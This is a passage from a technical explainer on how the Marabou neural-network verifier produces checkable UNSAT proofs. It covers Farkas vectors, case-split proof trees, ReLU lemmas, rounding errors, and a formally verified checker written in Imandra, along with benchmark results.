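| Add −2 × row 1, which removes b1 | −2·x1 + 2·x2 − b2 = 0 | (−2, 1, 0, −2, 0) |

A solver could store such a list beside each row and update it at every step. Isac and colleagues point out that the tableau can do this by itself. They give each original row j an extra variable sj, which appears in no other row and whose lower and upper bounds are equal. (The fixed value is zero in the toy network; in a network with biases, it also carries the constant term.) Whatever simplex does to a row, it also does to the coefficients of these variables. The last row of the table then becomes

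−2·x1 + 2·x2 − b2 − 2·s1 + 1·s2 + 0·s3 − 2·s4 + 0·s5 = 0,

and the coefficients of s1 to s5 are w. Extracting the vector just means copying the last m entries of the row.

The row where simplex stops is always suitable, because simplex can report UNSAT in only two ways. In the first, some variable already has a lower bound above its upper bound. This happens at the toy leaf where the second neuron is inactive, because the property requires f2 to be at least 0.25 but the split sets it to 0.

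In the second case, simplex gets stuck. Suppose a row expresses a variable v as a sum of terms cj·vj, and v's current value is below its lower bound. To raise v, simplex would have to increase a variable with a positive coefficient or decrease one with a negative coefficient. It can do neither if the former are all at their upper bounds and the latter are all at their lower bounds. The right side of the row is then at its maximum, which equals v's current value. The row therefore proves a new upper bound on v that is below its lower bound, so this case also produces a variable with contradictory bounds. If v is stuck above its upper bound, the same reasoning applies with the directions reversed.

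Moving v to the other side of the row gives an equation whose Δ is the current value of v minus its lower bound. At the toy leaf, b2 is stuck at −2 and must be at least 0, which gives the Δ of −2 found above. If v is stuck above its upper bound, the solver reverses the signs in w first. The procedure also explains why a Farkas vector always exists. With suitable rules for choosing its steps, simplex always finishes, and if it finishes without a solution and the original bounds are consistent, it has found a row that supplies w.

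If a variable's original lower bound exceeds its upper bound, Isac and colleagues record the variable's name instead of a vector. At the leaf with f2, a vector would also work, because row 3 gives f2 − y = 0 and the left side is at most 0 − 0.25. In general, such a vector may not exist. For example, if no equation contains the variable, no combination of rows can show the contradiction, which is why the lemma requires li ≤ ui. The name is not enough if the solver derived one of the bounds during the search, because the proof must then justify that bound too.

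Commercial solvers can supply similar vectors. For an infeasible problem, Gurobi's *FarkasDual* attribute contains multipliers that combine the constraints into a single constraint that no values within the variables' bounds can satisfy. Anyone can compute Δ from these multipliers and the original constraints.

### The size of the vector and the cost of checking it

A Farkas vector has one entry for each row of the tableau. In the encoding with the extra variables a, a network has two equations for each ReLU neuron, one for the weighted sum and one for a = f − b, plus one for each output. The ACAS-Xu networks have six hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons and five outputs, which makes 605 rows. The vector w takes up about 5 kilobytes in double precision, however long simplex took to find it.

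To check w, a program computes wᵀ·A, multiplies each resulting coefficient by the appropriate bound, adds the products and tests whether the total is negative. Most entries of A are zero and can be skipped. The tableau for an ACAS-Xu network contains 13,000 weights and fewer than 2,000 other nonzero entries, so the check takes roughly 16,000 multiplications at most, compared with ten for the toy leaf.

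Solving the problem again would take much more computation than checking w. Each step of simplex can change more than 100,000 entries in a tableau of this size, and the number of steps isn't known in advance. The solver also needs division, rules for choosing the steps, and safeguards against repeating them forever, none of which checking w needs. The check is also short enough to do in exact arithmetic.

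Farina explains that both "yes" and "no" answers to linear programming problems have short evidence. A proof for a whole network can still be very long, because it needs such evidence for every leaf.

Checking a complete proof took far less time than solving the query when Desmartin and colleagues ran Marabou on a collision-avoidance network with 137 ReLU neurons and a robot controller with 32. Solving a query took 5.40 and 5.62 seconds on average, respectively, while Marabou's own checker took 0.003 and 0.03 seconds to check the proof. They had turned off the bound-tightening lemmas and left out proofs larger than 5 megabytes, so these were fairly easy cases.

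Isac and colleagues report in their work on proof minimization that the unshortened proofs for ACAS-Xu contained about 302,000 vectors on average. Checking a proof took 66 seconds, or about a fifth of a millisecond per vector, while solving a query took 266 seconds. But on a larger image classifier, with seven layers of 250 neurons, checking took 1,633 seconds and solving took 1,278. Each vector there took about 33 milliseconds to check. One likely reason is that the checker has to combine the original rows again for every vector, and this network has more than half a million weights, whereas the solver can reuse much of its work from one step to the next.

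## From single subproblems to a proof of the whole query

A Farkas vector shows that one leaf has no solution. A proof of the whole query must include such evidence for every leaf and the tree of case splits, which lets a checker confirm that the leaves cover every case. In 2022, Isac and colleagues extended Marabou to record both, making it the first verifier to do so.

### Explaining the bounds that the solver derives

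The bounds that come from the query or from a split are called ground bounds. Verifiers also derive many tighter bounds as they search, and these are called dynamic bounds. A common way to derive them is interval propagation, which takes an equation for one variable, xi = c1·x1 + … + cn·xn, and puts the current bounds of the other variables into it:

u′(xi) = (sum of cj·u′(xj) over all positive cj) + (sum of cj·l′(xj) over all negative cj).

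Here u′ and l′ are the tightest bounds known so far, whether ground or dynamic. The solver adopts the new upper bound if it is smaller than the old one. For a lower bound, u′ and l′ change places.

Dynamic bounds complicate the proof. The solver may derive a variable's lower and upper bounds through a long chain of tightenings before finding that the lower bound exceeds the upper. The checker starts from the ground bounds, so the proof has to derive the contradiction from them.

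The obvious solution, storing a vector for every tightening, can take a lot of memory because a single run can include many thousands of tightenings. In an ACAS-Xu network, where a vector takes about 5 kilobytes, 100,000 tightenings would need roughly 500 megabytes. Much of that memory would be wasted because many of the bounds are not used in the final contradiction.

Isac and colleagues instead keep two vectors for each variable x. The vector f_u(x) explains the current upper bound, and f_l(x) explains the current lower bound. (These are unrelated to the neuron outputs f1 and f2.) When Marabou tightens a bound, it overwrites the corresponding vector. Each vector shows how to derive its bound directly from the original equations and the ground bounds, so Marabou can discard the intermediate steps.

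With n variables and m equations, the vectors contain 2·n·m numbers and take O(n·m) space, however many bounds the solver derives. In the encoding with the extra variables a, an ACAS-Xu network has 605 equations and 910 variables: five inputs, five outputs and three variables for each of the 300 ReLUs. The vectors then contain about 1.1 million numbers, or 9 megabytes in double precision.

### The update rule

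Multiplying each row of the tableau by the corresponding entry of f_u(x) and adding the results gives an expression that equals zero. Adding x gives an expression that equals x, and its largest value within the ground bounds is the upper bound on x. If f_u(x) is zero, the expression is just x, which gives x's own ground bound, so all the vectors start at zero.

Suppose Marabou tightens the upper bound of xi with an equation e, written as c1·x1 + … + cn·xn − xi = 0. It then sets

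f_u(xi) := (sum of cj·f_u(xj) over all positive cj) + (sum of cj·f_l(xj) over all negative cj) + coef(e),

where coef(e) is the list of multipliers that produces e from the original rows. Simplex already has this list, as the previous section explained. For a lower bound, f_u and f_l change places.

In the toy query with both ReLUs active, the tableau has five rows, and Marabou can derive three bounds in succession:

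| Equation | New bound | New vector |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1: b1 = x1 − x2 | b1 ≥ 2 − 1 = 1 | f_l(b1) = (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) |
| Row 4: f1 = b1 | f1 ≥ 1 | f_l(f1) = f_l(b1) + (0, 0, 0, 1, 0) = (1, 0, 0, 1, 0) |
| Row 2: b2 = −2·f1 | b2 ≤ −2·1 = −2 | f_u(b2) = −2·f_l(f1) + (0, 1, 0, 0, 0) = (−2, 1, 0, −2, 0) |

Marabou derived f1 ≥ 1 from the dynamic bound b1 ≥ 1, but the vector for f1 does not depend on that bound. It adds rows 1 and 4, which gives (x1 − x2 − b1) + (b1 − f1) = 0, so f1 = x1 − x2. The query requires x1 ≥ 2 and x2 ≤ 1, so f1 ≥ 1.

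When a variable's lower bound exceeds its upper bound, the Farkas vector for the contradiction is

w = f_u(x) − f_l(x).

In the example, b2 ≤ −2 contradicts the split's ground bound b2 ≥ 0, whose vector is zero. So w is (−2, 1, 0, −2, 0), the vector checked by hand in the previous section.

This subtraction works for any variable. Let F_u and F_l be the expressions that the two vectors produce. F_u + x is at most u′(x), and F_l + x is at least l′(x). Subtracting the second from the first cancels x, so F_u − F_l is at most u′(x) − l′(x), which is negative. The vector w produces F_u − F_l, so it passes the Farkas test.

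The update rule itself has a similar justification. Let Fj be the expression for the vector that the rule uses for xj. The rule gives Fi = (sum of cj·Fj) + (sum of cj·xj) − xi, so

Fi + xi = sum of cj·(Fj + xj).

If every Fj + xj respects the current bound on xj, the right side is at most the new bound u′(xi). Isac and colleagues prove by induction on the number of updates that the vectors always respect the bounds. They do so at the start, when the vectors are all zero, and each update preserves this property.

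A vector can prove a tighter bound than the solver recorded. Suppose p and q lie between 0 and 1, with x = p + q, y = p − q and z = x + y. Interval propagation gives x ≤ 2 and y ≤ 1, so z ≤ 3. The vector for z combines all three equations into z = 2·p, which proves z ≤ 2.

### What changes at a case split

Each case split creates two children in the proof tree. The inactive child adds the bounds b ≤ 0 and f ≤ 0. The active child adds b ≥ 0 and either the row f = b or, in the later encoding, the bound a ≤ 0.

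These bounds are assumptions that define the case, so they need no derivation. Marabou makes them ground bounds of the child and resets their vectors to zero. It resets f_u(b) and f_u(f) in the inactive child. In the active child, it resets f_l(b) and, in the later encoding, f_u(a).

The child inherits all the other dynamic bounds and their vectors from its parent. If the split added a row to the tableau, each inherited vector needs an extra entry, which is zero because the earlier derivations did not use that row.

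Inherited vectors remain valid because a split can only tighten ground bounds. Isac and colleagues give the example of a variable y whose vector proves y ≤ u(x) − l(z). With x ≤ 4 and z ≥ 1, this gives y ≤ 3. If a split lowers the upper bound of x to 2, the same vector proves y ≤ 1. This is tighter than the bound the solver recorded, so the recorded bound still holds.

When Marabou finishes with a child and backtracks, it restores the ground bounds that applied before the split. Otherwise, an assumption such as b1 ≤ 0 could end up in a proof about the active case.

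### The complete tree for the toy query

The table shows what the proof stores at each node of the toy query's tree. The proof does not use the upper bounds of 0.5 that Isac and colleagues assumed for b1 and f1.

| Node | New ground bounds | New row | What the proof stores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | | | Split on the first ReLU |
| First ReLU inactive | b1 ≤ 0, f1 ≤ 0 | | (−1, 0, 0) |
| First ReLU active | b1 ≥ 0 | Row 4: f1 = b1 | Split on the second ReLU |
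| First active, second inactive | b2 ≤ 0, f2 ≤ 0 | | The name f2 |
| Both active | b2 ≥ 0 | Row 5: f2 = b2 | (−2, 1, 0, −2, 0) |

**First ReLU inactive.** In this case, the tableau has only its three original rows. Row 1 gives b1 ≥ 1, with f_l(b1) = (1, 0, 0). The split requires b1 ≤ 0, and f_u(b1) is zero, so w = (0, 0, 0) − (1, 0, 0) = (−1, 0, 0). This vector gives the equation −x1 + x2 + b1 = 0, whose left side is at most −2 + 1 + 0 = −1.

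When the first ReLU is active and the second is inactive, the property requires f2 ≥ 0.25 and the split requires f2 ≤ 0. Both are ground bounds with zero vectors, so f_u(f2) − f_l(f2) is also zero and does not prove the contradiction. Marabou therefore stores the variable's name, and the checker compares the variable's two bounds directly.

The leaf with **both ReLUs active** is the one from the table of derived bounds above. After the split on the second ReLU, Marabou needs only b2 ≤ −2 to reach the contradiction.

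The complete proof consists of the two splits, eight numbers and the name of a variable. Another proof needs only one split. If Marabou splits on the second ReLU first, the inactive child again has contradictory bounds on f2. In the active child, adding row 2 to the new row b2 − f2 = 0 gives −2·f1 − f2 = 0. Since f1 is at least 0 and f2 is at least 0.25, the left side is at most −0.25, so the equation cannot hold. Both children are therefore leaves.

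*Learning to Split* (2025), which uses reinforcement learning to choose the splits, gives another small example. Splitting on one neuron immediately rules out a whole branch, while starting with the other leaves the first neuron's phase undecided in both branches. A better splitting strategy therefore shortens both the search and the proof.

### Deductions that use the ReLU function

Solvers also derive bounds from the ReLU function. Suppose f = ReLU(b) and the solver has shown that b lies between −2 and −1. The neuron must be inactive, so f is 0. But if f's upper bound is still 3, the linear constraints allow b = −1 and f = 3, because the tableau does not contain the ReLU function. The later encoding also allows this, with a = f − b = 4.

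No Farkas vector can prove f ≤ 0 here. A Farkas vector only combines equations and bounds, so anything it proves holds for every solution of the linear constraints, including the one with f = 3.

Isac and colleagues record such deductions as bound-tightening lemmas. Each lemma contains the bound that caused the deduction, a Farkas vector that proves this bound, the new bound and the rule that connects the two. The verifier and the checker must agree on the permitted rules in advance. The 2022 version has five:

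| Known bound | New bound | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| f ≥ p, where p > 0 | b ≥ p | A positive output equals the input |
| b ≥ p, where p > 0 | f ≥ p | A positive input passes through unchanged |
| f ≤ q | b ≤ q | The input is never larger than the output |
| b ≤ q, where q ≤ 0 | f ≤ 0 | The neuron is inactive |
| b ≤ q, where q > 0 | f ≤ q | The output is either b or 0 |

For example, if b and f both have an upper bound of 7 and the solver lowers f's bound to 5, it can also lower b's to 5. The lemma stores f_u(f), which proves f ≤ 5, and a reference to the rule that b cannot exceed f.

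Some of these deductions have a Farkas vector if the tableau contains a suitable equation. In an active child, the row f = b lets us transfer bounds between b and f. In the later encoding, the equation f − b − a = 0 with a ≥ 0 proves b ≤ f in every node, so it can justify b ≤ 5 in the example. It cannot justify f ≤ 0 from b ≤ 0, so that deduction still needs a lemma.

After storing a lemma, Marabou treats the new bound as a ground bound and resets its vector to zero. Marabou can then use the bound in later vectors without explaining it again. The lemma applies only in the node where Marabou derived it and in that node's descendants, because it may depend on the assumptions of a split.

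Lemmas can make splits unnecessary. The toy query has a proof that consists of the root alone:

1. Row 1 gives b1 ≥ 1, with the vector (1, 0, 0). A positive input passes through unchanged, so the first lemma is f1 ≥ 1.
2. Row 2 now gives b2 ≤ −2, with the vector (0, 1, 0). The second neuron is therefore inactive, and the second lemma is f2 ≤ 0.
3. The property requires f2 ≥ 0.25, so the bounds on f2 contradict each other.

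In the three-leaf tree, the step from b1 ≥ 1 to f1 ≥ 1 used row 4, which exists only after a split. Here, the step uses the lemma instead.

Each lemma may rely only on earlier ones. Otherwise, a proof could use b ≥ 1 to justify f ≥ 1 and then f ≥ 1 to justify b ≥ 1. This circular argument would establish neither bound, even though each step follows the permitted rules.

Lemmas also take up more space as the search continues. Marabou can overwrite the vector for a dynamic bound, but it must keep a lemma as long as a later step might depend on it. The O(n·m) limit therefore does not apply to lemmas.

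The 2022 method stores every lemma as soon as Marabou learns it, even if no leaf later needs it. For example, in the small network that Isac and colleagues use to explain PICID, the second neuron has the input b2 = 2·i2 + i3, which cannot be negative because i2 and i3 are at least 0. The proof therefore includes the lemma a2 ≤ 0 at the root. But the leaf from the previous section uses only the lower bound of a2, so it does not need the lemma. In later work, Isac and colleagues remove such lemmas from the proof.

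The same approach extends to other piecewise-linear functions, such as absolute value and max pooling, if the proof format includes suitable rules and a branch for each linear piece. Smooth functions such as sigmoid and tanh have no linear pieces, and the 2022 method does not cover them.

It does not cover all of Marabou's reasoning about ReLU networks either. Isac and colleagues turned off the bound-tightening components that they had not yet extended to record vectors. They left preprocessing on, although it runs before Marabou starts recording the proof. The proof shows only that the preprocessed query is UNSAT, so a mistake during preprocessing could go unnoticed.

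### Why the tree proves that the query is UNSAT

Suppose a query has a valid proof tree but also has a solution V, an assignment that satisfies all the equations, bounds and ReLU constraints. V can be followed down the tree from the root:

- **At a lemma,** V satisfies the known bound, because a Farkas vector proves it from constraints that V satisfies. V also satisfies the ReLU constraint, so it must satisfy the new bound.
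- **At a split,** V's value for b is either at least 0 or at most 0. If it is at least 0, then f = b and V satisfies all the constraints of the active child. If it is at most 0, then f = 0 and V satisfies those of the inactive child.
- **At a leaf,** V satisfies all the linear constraints. But the leaf's Farkas vector, or its pair of contradictory bounds, shows that they have no solution.

The tree is finite, so V must eventually reach a leaf, where it cannot exist. The query therefore has no solution.

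If b is exactly 0, V satisfies the constraints of both children. This overlap is harmless, but a gap between the children would make the proof unsound. For example, if a proof split a neuron into b ≥ 0 and b ≤ −1, it would miss any solution with b = −0.5, even if the proofs for both children were valid.

A split must also match a real ReLU constraint of the query. Suppose a proof of the toy query split on b1 and f2 as though f2 were ReLU(b1). One child would require f2 = b1 and the other b1 ≤ 0. For the input x1 = 2, x2 = 0, the network has b1 = 2 and f2 = 0, which fits neither child, so such a tree could miss a bad input.

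Desmartin and colleagues proved the argument about leaves and splits in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover. Working up from the leaves, they showed that if both children of a split are UNSAT, so is their parent. Their proof also allows splits on a single variable x, with x ≤ k in one child and x ≥ k in the other. The two children cover every case for any number k, and such splits can divide the input range as well as the ReLU phases.

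### How large a proof can become

Every lemma and almost every leaf contains a vector with one entry for each row of the tableau. In the later encoding, the number of rows is fixed, so the size of the proof depends on the number of lemmas and leaves. An average unshortened ACAS-Xu proof has 302,000 vectors, which would take up about 1.5 gigabytes if the verifier wrote out every entry, including the zeros.

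A tree with k binary splits has k + 1 leaves. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) points out that even a small network's proof may need a lot of memory, because the tree can grow exponentially. An ACAS-Xu network has 300 ReLUs, which have 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰) combinations of phases.

Real trees can be far smaller, because one leaf can rule out many combinations at once. In a network with n ReLUs, a leaf reached after d splits on different ReLUs covers 2ⁿ⁻ᵈ combinations. In the toy tree, the leaf where the first ReLU is inactive covers both phases of the second. The ACAS-Xu proofs from 2022 averaged about 13,000 leaves.

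Better splits and more lemmas can shorten many proofs, but probably no method can keep the length of every proof bounded by a polynomial in the size of the query. Such a method would imply that NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists expect to be false.

Neural network verification is NP-complete, so every problem in NP can be translated efficiently into a verification query. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) gives a translation from 3SAT, the version of SAT in which each clause has three literals. The paper also supplies a polynomial bound missing from an earlier proof that verification is in NP.

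If every UNSAT query had a short proof that a program could check quickly, one could prove a logical formula unsatisfiable by translating it into a network and giving the network's UNSAT proof. Every unsatisfiable formula would then have such a proof, and so would every "no" answer to any other problem in NP, which would mean that NP = coNP.

The argument applies to every proof format that a program can check in polynomial time, so replacing Marabou's format with a better one would not avoid it. But it concerns only the worst case and does not identify any network that needs a long proof. Even if NP = coNP, Marabou's proofs could still be long, because the short evidence might take a different form from a tree of case splits.

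## Checking a proof, and proving the checker correct

A proof checker reads a query and a proof tree, then accepts the tree or stops at a step that fails. The proof already records the splits and bounds, so the checker doesn't have to search for them. Isac and colleagues describe the check as a single pass through the tree, one branch at a time.

### The checking algorithm

The checker keeps its own list of equations and bounds and works as follows:

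1. At the root, it confirms that the equations, bounds and ReLU constraints in the proof match the query.
2. At each split, it confirms that the two children are the two phases of a ReLU constraint in the query.
3. When it enters a child, it adds the split's bounds, and any new row, to its list. When it leaves the child, it goes back to the parent's list.
4. It checks the lemmas at each node in order and adopts the new bound from each lemma that passes.
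5. At each leaf, it combines the rows using the stored vector and confirms that the largest value of the result within the current bounds is negative. If the leaf contains a variable's name instead, it compares that variable's two bounds.

A checker rejects the proof if any part of the tree fails. Desmartin and colleagues point out that it can also report which part failed, and therefore where in the search Marabou went wrong.

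The comparison at the root matters because Marabou starts with bounds on the hidden neurons as well as on the inputs and outputs. It calculates the hidden-neuron bounds by propagating the input ranges through the network. These bounds are not part of the property, so a bug could make them wrong. For example, the version of the toy query that allows any y from 0 to 0.5 is SAT, because x1 = 2, x2 = 0 is a bad input. If the root also contained the assumed bound b1 ≤ 0.5, which contradicts the first row, the checker would still accept the root as a leaf. To prevent this, the checker has to recompute the starting bounds from the network and the property, or require a proof of them.

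The difficulty of checking a split depends on the file format. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2023) describes a checker for proofs in which each child carries its own split, so the checker has to confirm that the two children are opposite phases of the same ReLU. In their 2025 checker, the parent stores the split once and the checker works out both children's bounds. This prevents a gap between the bounds, such as the one between b ≥ 0 and b ≤ −1, but the checker must still catch faulty proofs that name variables that don't belong to the same ReLU.

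Checking a lemma takes more work than checking a leaf. The 2023 paper gives an example with three ReLUs, in which b3 = f2 − f1, the output y equals f3, and the property requires y ≥ 2. The root contains a lemma that f3 is at most 1. The lemma's vector selects the row f2 − f1 − b3 = 0, which rearranges to b3 = f2 − f1. Since f2 is at most 1 and f1 is at least 0, b3 is at most 1. The checker confirms that this is the bound the lemma starts from, that b3 and f3 belong to the same ReLU, and that one of the five permitted rules leads from b3 ≤ 1 to f3 ≤ 1. It then lowers the bound on f3. The example proof goes on to split the third ReLU, but it could have stopped here, because y equals f3 and can't be both at most 1 and at least 2.

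### How rounding breaks a proof

The solver computes its vectors in floating point, often after thousands of row operations, so their entries can be slightly wrong. Terms that should cancel then leave a small remainder. This is often harmless, because the test doesn't require the terms to cancel. If every variable has a lower and an upper bound, any vector w gives a finite maximum, and w is a valid proof if that maximum is negative when recomputed in exact arithmetic.

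In the toy leaf with both ReLUs active, the correct vector is (−2, 1, 0, −2, 0) and the maximum is −2. Suppose rounding changes the first entry to −2.01. The combined equation becomes

−2.01·x1 + 2.01·x2 + 0.01·b1 − b2 = 0.

The b1 terms no longer cancel. With b1 ≤ 0.5, the left side is at most −4.02 + 2.01 + 0.005 − 0 = −2.005, so the vector still proves the contradiction. Without that assumed bound, b1 can be as large as 3 − (−1) = 4, and the maximum is −1.97, which is still negative.

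An error of δ in a variable's coefficient changes the maximum by at most |δ| times the largest absolute value the variable can take. An error of e in the first entry of w changes the coefficients of x1, x2 and b1 by e each. The absolute values of those variables are at most 3, 1 and 4, so the maximum changes by at most 8·|e|. Any error smaller than 0.25 is therefore harmless at this leaf.

Other leaves have less room for error. If the correct maximum were −0.000001, a tiny error could make it positive. Wide bounds also magnify errors. If the only known upper bound on b1 were 1,000, the remainder 0.01·b1 could add 10, and the maximum in the example would be 7.99. If b1 had no upper bound, there would be no maximum. In each case the checker would reject the vector, even though the leaf is contradictory.

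Rounding can also invalidate a lemma's proof. Suppose the solver recorded b ≤ 0 and derived f ≤ 0, but the exact calculation gives only b ≤ 10⁻¹². The rule for inactive neurons then no longer applies, and the rule for positive bounds gives only f ≤ 10⁻¹². That might be enough for the rest of the proof, but it is weaker than the lemma's bound.

These failures only cause false alarms. Rounding in the checker is more serious. Cordeiro and colleagues note that Marabou's own C++ checker uses floating-point arithmetic, so it can lose a small number when adding it to a huge one, as MIPVerify did. If the largest values of a leaf's terms are 10¹⁷, 5, −10¹⁷ and −1, the exact sum is 4, but adding from left to right loses the 5 and gives −1, so the checker accepts a vector that is not a valid proof.

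A checker can avoid rounding errors with moderate extra computation. Every floating-point number is a whole number times a power of two, and so are all sums and products of such numbers. Since the check involves no division, the checker can carry it out exactly with long whole numbers.

### Solving a failed leaf again

A leaf can fail the check even if the verifier's answer was right, so Isac and colleagues pass each failed leaf to an SMT solver, which normally uses exact arithmetic. If the solver confirms that the leaf is UNSAT and produces a proof, that proof can replace the faulty vector in the tree.

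SMT solvers are far too slow for whole networks, but a leaf is much easier because the splits above it have fixed many of the phases. In the 2022 tests on ACAS-Xu, the solver cvc5 proved each of the 77 failed leaves UNSAT in under 20 seconds, so Marabou's answers at those leaves were right and only the vectors were faulty.

If cvc5 supplies only an answer, the user has to trust cvc5 as well as the checker. If it supplies a proof, the checker must be able to check that proof, which may not be a single Farkas vector. cvc5 might also find a solution to the leaf's linear constraints. If that solution also satisfies the remaining ReLU constraints, it is a bad input and the verifier's UNSAT result was wrong. Otherwise, the leaf needs more splits.

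### Proposals for proofs in exact fractions

Another approach is to require exact fractions in the proof itself. Gokavarapu (2025), in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks*, proposes two small checkers for this. Both work on a system of inequalities A·v ≤ b and a list y of nonnegative multipliers:

- CheckFarkas applies the textbook Farkas condition: yᵀ·A must be exactly zero and yᵀ·b negative.
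- CheckEntail accepts a new inequality cᵀ·v ≤ τ if yᵀ·A is exactly c and yᵀ·b is at most τ.

The second can justify a tighter bound and so make a split unnecessary. In one example, a neuron has the input s = −2x − 1/5, where x is at least 0. Adding twice the inequality −x ≤ 0 to 2x + s ≤ −1/5 gives s ≤ −1/5, so the neuron is always inactive.

These checkers require exact equality, so they reject some proofs that the test on w accepts. For example, the multipliers (1, 1, 1) refute the constraints z1 ≤ 1/8, z2 ≤ 1/8 and z1 + z2 ≥ 1/3. If a solver returned (1, 1, 1.0001) instead, the combination would leave a remainder of −0.0001·(z1 + z2) and CheckFarkas would reject the proof. The proof would still be sound, because the combined inequality would require z1 + z2 to be more than 800, which the bounds rule out. The solver, or a program between it and the checker, would have to repair the multipliers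 first. The test on w needs no such repair because it uses the variables' bounds to account for the remainder.

Gokavarapu also proves that a contradictory system with d variables always has a proof with at most d + 1 nonzero multipliers, however many inequalities the system contains. An ACAS-Xu network has 910 variables, so the limit is 911, which is no improvement on the 605 entries of w. The limit could help when the solver has added many extra inequalities.

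A companion paper, *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (Gokavarapu, 2025), attaches such proofs to the phases they depend on. In the toy query, the vector for the last leaf shows that the two ReLUs can't both be active, so a solver could store this fact and reuse it in other branches. Both papers prove that their rules are sound but illustrate them only with small examples worked by hand. The companion paper outlines experiments but reports no results, so it is unclear how well the approach would work on real networks.

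### A verified checker in Imandra

Exact arithmetic removes rounding errors but not programming mistakes. A checker could skip a child, use an upper bound where it needs a lower one, or forget to restore a bound after a split. The 2025 checker by Desmartin and colleagues is written in Imandra, which lets programmers run code and prove theorems about it. This avoids a common weakness of such projects, in which researchers prove a mathematical model correct and then write the program that runs separately from it.

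Imandra's real numbers are exact. Its programs also don't overwrite data, so when the checker enters a child, it creates new lists of bounds and leaves the parent's unchanged, which avoids errors from failing to restore them later.

The checker treats each row of the tableau and each bound as a polynomial. It uses w to build the written-out form of the Farkas proof, in which every variable must cancel and a negative number must remain. For the rounded vector from the toy leaf, the combination is

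(−2.01·x1 + 2.01·x2 + 0.01·b1 − b2) + 2.01·(x1 − 2) + 2.01·(1 − x2) + 0.01·(0.5 − b1) + 1·(b2 − 0) = −2.005.

The variables cancel exactly, although one entry of w is wrong. Desmartin and colleagues chose this polynomial form of the Farkas lemma because Imandra can automate proofs about polynomials more easily than proofs about matrices. They then had to prove that if the polynomial system has no solution, neither does the original problem, which consists of the tableau and its bounds. This took some effort in Imandra because one part of the code finds a bound by its position in a list and another goes through the list element by element.

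For a split on f = ReLU(b), with a = f − b, the checker sets these bounds:

| Child | b | f | a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inactive | Upper bound 0 | Both bounds 0 | Unchanged |
| Active | Lower bound 0 | Unchanged | Both bounds 0 |

The covering lemma states that any assignment that satisfies the parent's bounds and the ReLU constraint also satisfies the bounds of at least one child. Its proof handles the two signs of b separately, as in the argument about proof trees in the previous section.

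The code replaces the old bounds even if they were tighter. At the toy leaf where the second ReLU is inactive, it would replace f2 ≥ 0.25 with f2 = 0 and lose the direct contradiction between the bounds of f2. The checker is still sound, because looser bounds can only make a proof harder to accept. The leaf still has a proof, since y = f2 and y must be at least 0.25. But the proof has to contain the vector that selects the row for y = f2, because leaves in the Imandra format hold only vectors, not variable names.

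Together, these results give the soundness theorem: if the checker accepts a tree for a tableau A, bounds l and u, and a set C of ReLU constraints, then no assignment satisfies all of them. The theorem assumes that the tableau, the bounds and the assignment have matching sizes and that every ReLU split corresponds to a constraint in C. The checker tests the splits and the sizes in the file when it runs. Desmartin and colleagues also had to prove that these conditions still hold in every child node. Imandra generated the structure of the induction automatically, and they supplied the intermediate lemmas.

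### Testing the verified checker

The test used the collision-avoidance network with 137 ReLUs and the robot controller with 32. The times are averages per query.

| | Collision avoidance | Robot controller |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs that Marabou produced | 293 | 213 |
| Proofs under 5 MB, which the test used | 276 | 180 |
| Proofs that both checkers accepted | 276 | 180 |
| Marabou's time to solve the query | 5.40 s | 5.62 s |
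| C++ checker's time | 0.003 s | 0.03 s |
| Imandra checker's time | 24.64 s | 26.72 s |

All 456 proofs passed in exact arithmetic, so rounding had not invalidated any of them. The test is weaker evidence about difficult queries, because it used no ReLU lemmas and left out 50 larger proofs. The two checkers agreed every time, so the verified checker caught no errors that the other missed.

The Imandra checker took more than four times as long as Marabou took to find the answer. It was roughly 8,000 times slower than the C++ checker on the first benchmark and 900 times slower on the second. Desmartin and colleagues suspect that the slowness comes mainly from exact arithmetic and the use of lists, which they kept because lists are easier to reason about. A program has to step through the first 99 numbers in a list to reach the hundredth, and most of the entries in a tableau are zeros.

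Their 2023 experiments give a better idea of what could be improved. They ran an earlier, unverified version of the checker on five ACAS-Xu proofs that included lemmas. It stored vectors either as lists or in a sparse form that omits zeros, and it could either check the lemmas or accept them without checking. The times are in seconds.

| Network and property | C++, full check | Lists, lemmas trusted | Lists, full check | Sparse, lemmas trusted | Sparse, full check |
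|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 9), property 3 | 5 | 167 | 878 | 15 | 4,785 |
| (2, 9), property 4 | 6 | 207 | 1,020 | 11 | 8,818 |
| (3, 7), property 3 | 11 | 300 | 1,494 | 25 | 1,639 |
| (5, 7), property 3 | 3 | 58 | 311 | 50 | 12,276 |
| (5, 9), property 3 | 15 | 425 | 2,210 | 31 | 6,265 |

When the checker used lists, checking the lemmas took about 80 percent of the time. The sparse form was much faster than lists when the checker accepted the lemmas without checking them, but slower when it checked them. This suggests that the lemma code was inefficient, rather than that exact arithmetic has to be this slow.

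Skipping the lemma checks to save time is unsafe. In the satisfiable version of the toy query, a false lemma f1 ≤ 0 would contradict f1 ≥ b1 ≥ 1. A checker that trusted the lemma would therefore accept a proof of UNSAT for a query that has a bad input.

### What the soundness theorem does not cover

The largest gap is in the handling of ReLU lemmas, which Desmartin and colleagues implemented in Imandra but have not proved sound. The verified function ignores lemmas stored in the tree, so it remains sound, but it will usually reject a proof whose leaves depend on them. A user can tell Marabou to work without lemmas, as in the test, but the search then needs more splits. Desmartin and colleagues consider lemmas essential for larger queries, so the verified checker can't yet handle most proofs from those queries, where reliable checking is most needed.

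The theorem also takes as given the tableau, bounds and ReLU constraints that Marabou writes into the proof file. It doesn't establish that they describe the right network and property, so another program still has to compare the file with the original query. Both that program and Imandra have to be trusted.

Desmartin and colleagues plan to extend the theorem to whole verification queries, and then to properties written in Vehicle, a language for stating requirements on neural networks. In *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025), Ekaterina Komendantskaya, one of the checker's authors, describes the checker as the first certified one for neural network verification. She says verifiers that give probabilistic guarantees will soon need certificates too, and suggests the proof assistant Rocq for them because it has strong probability theory libraries.

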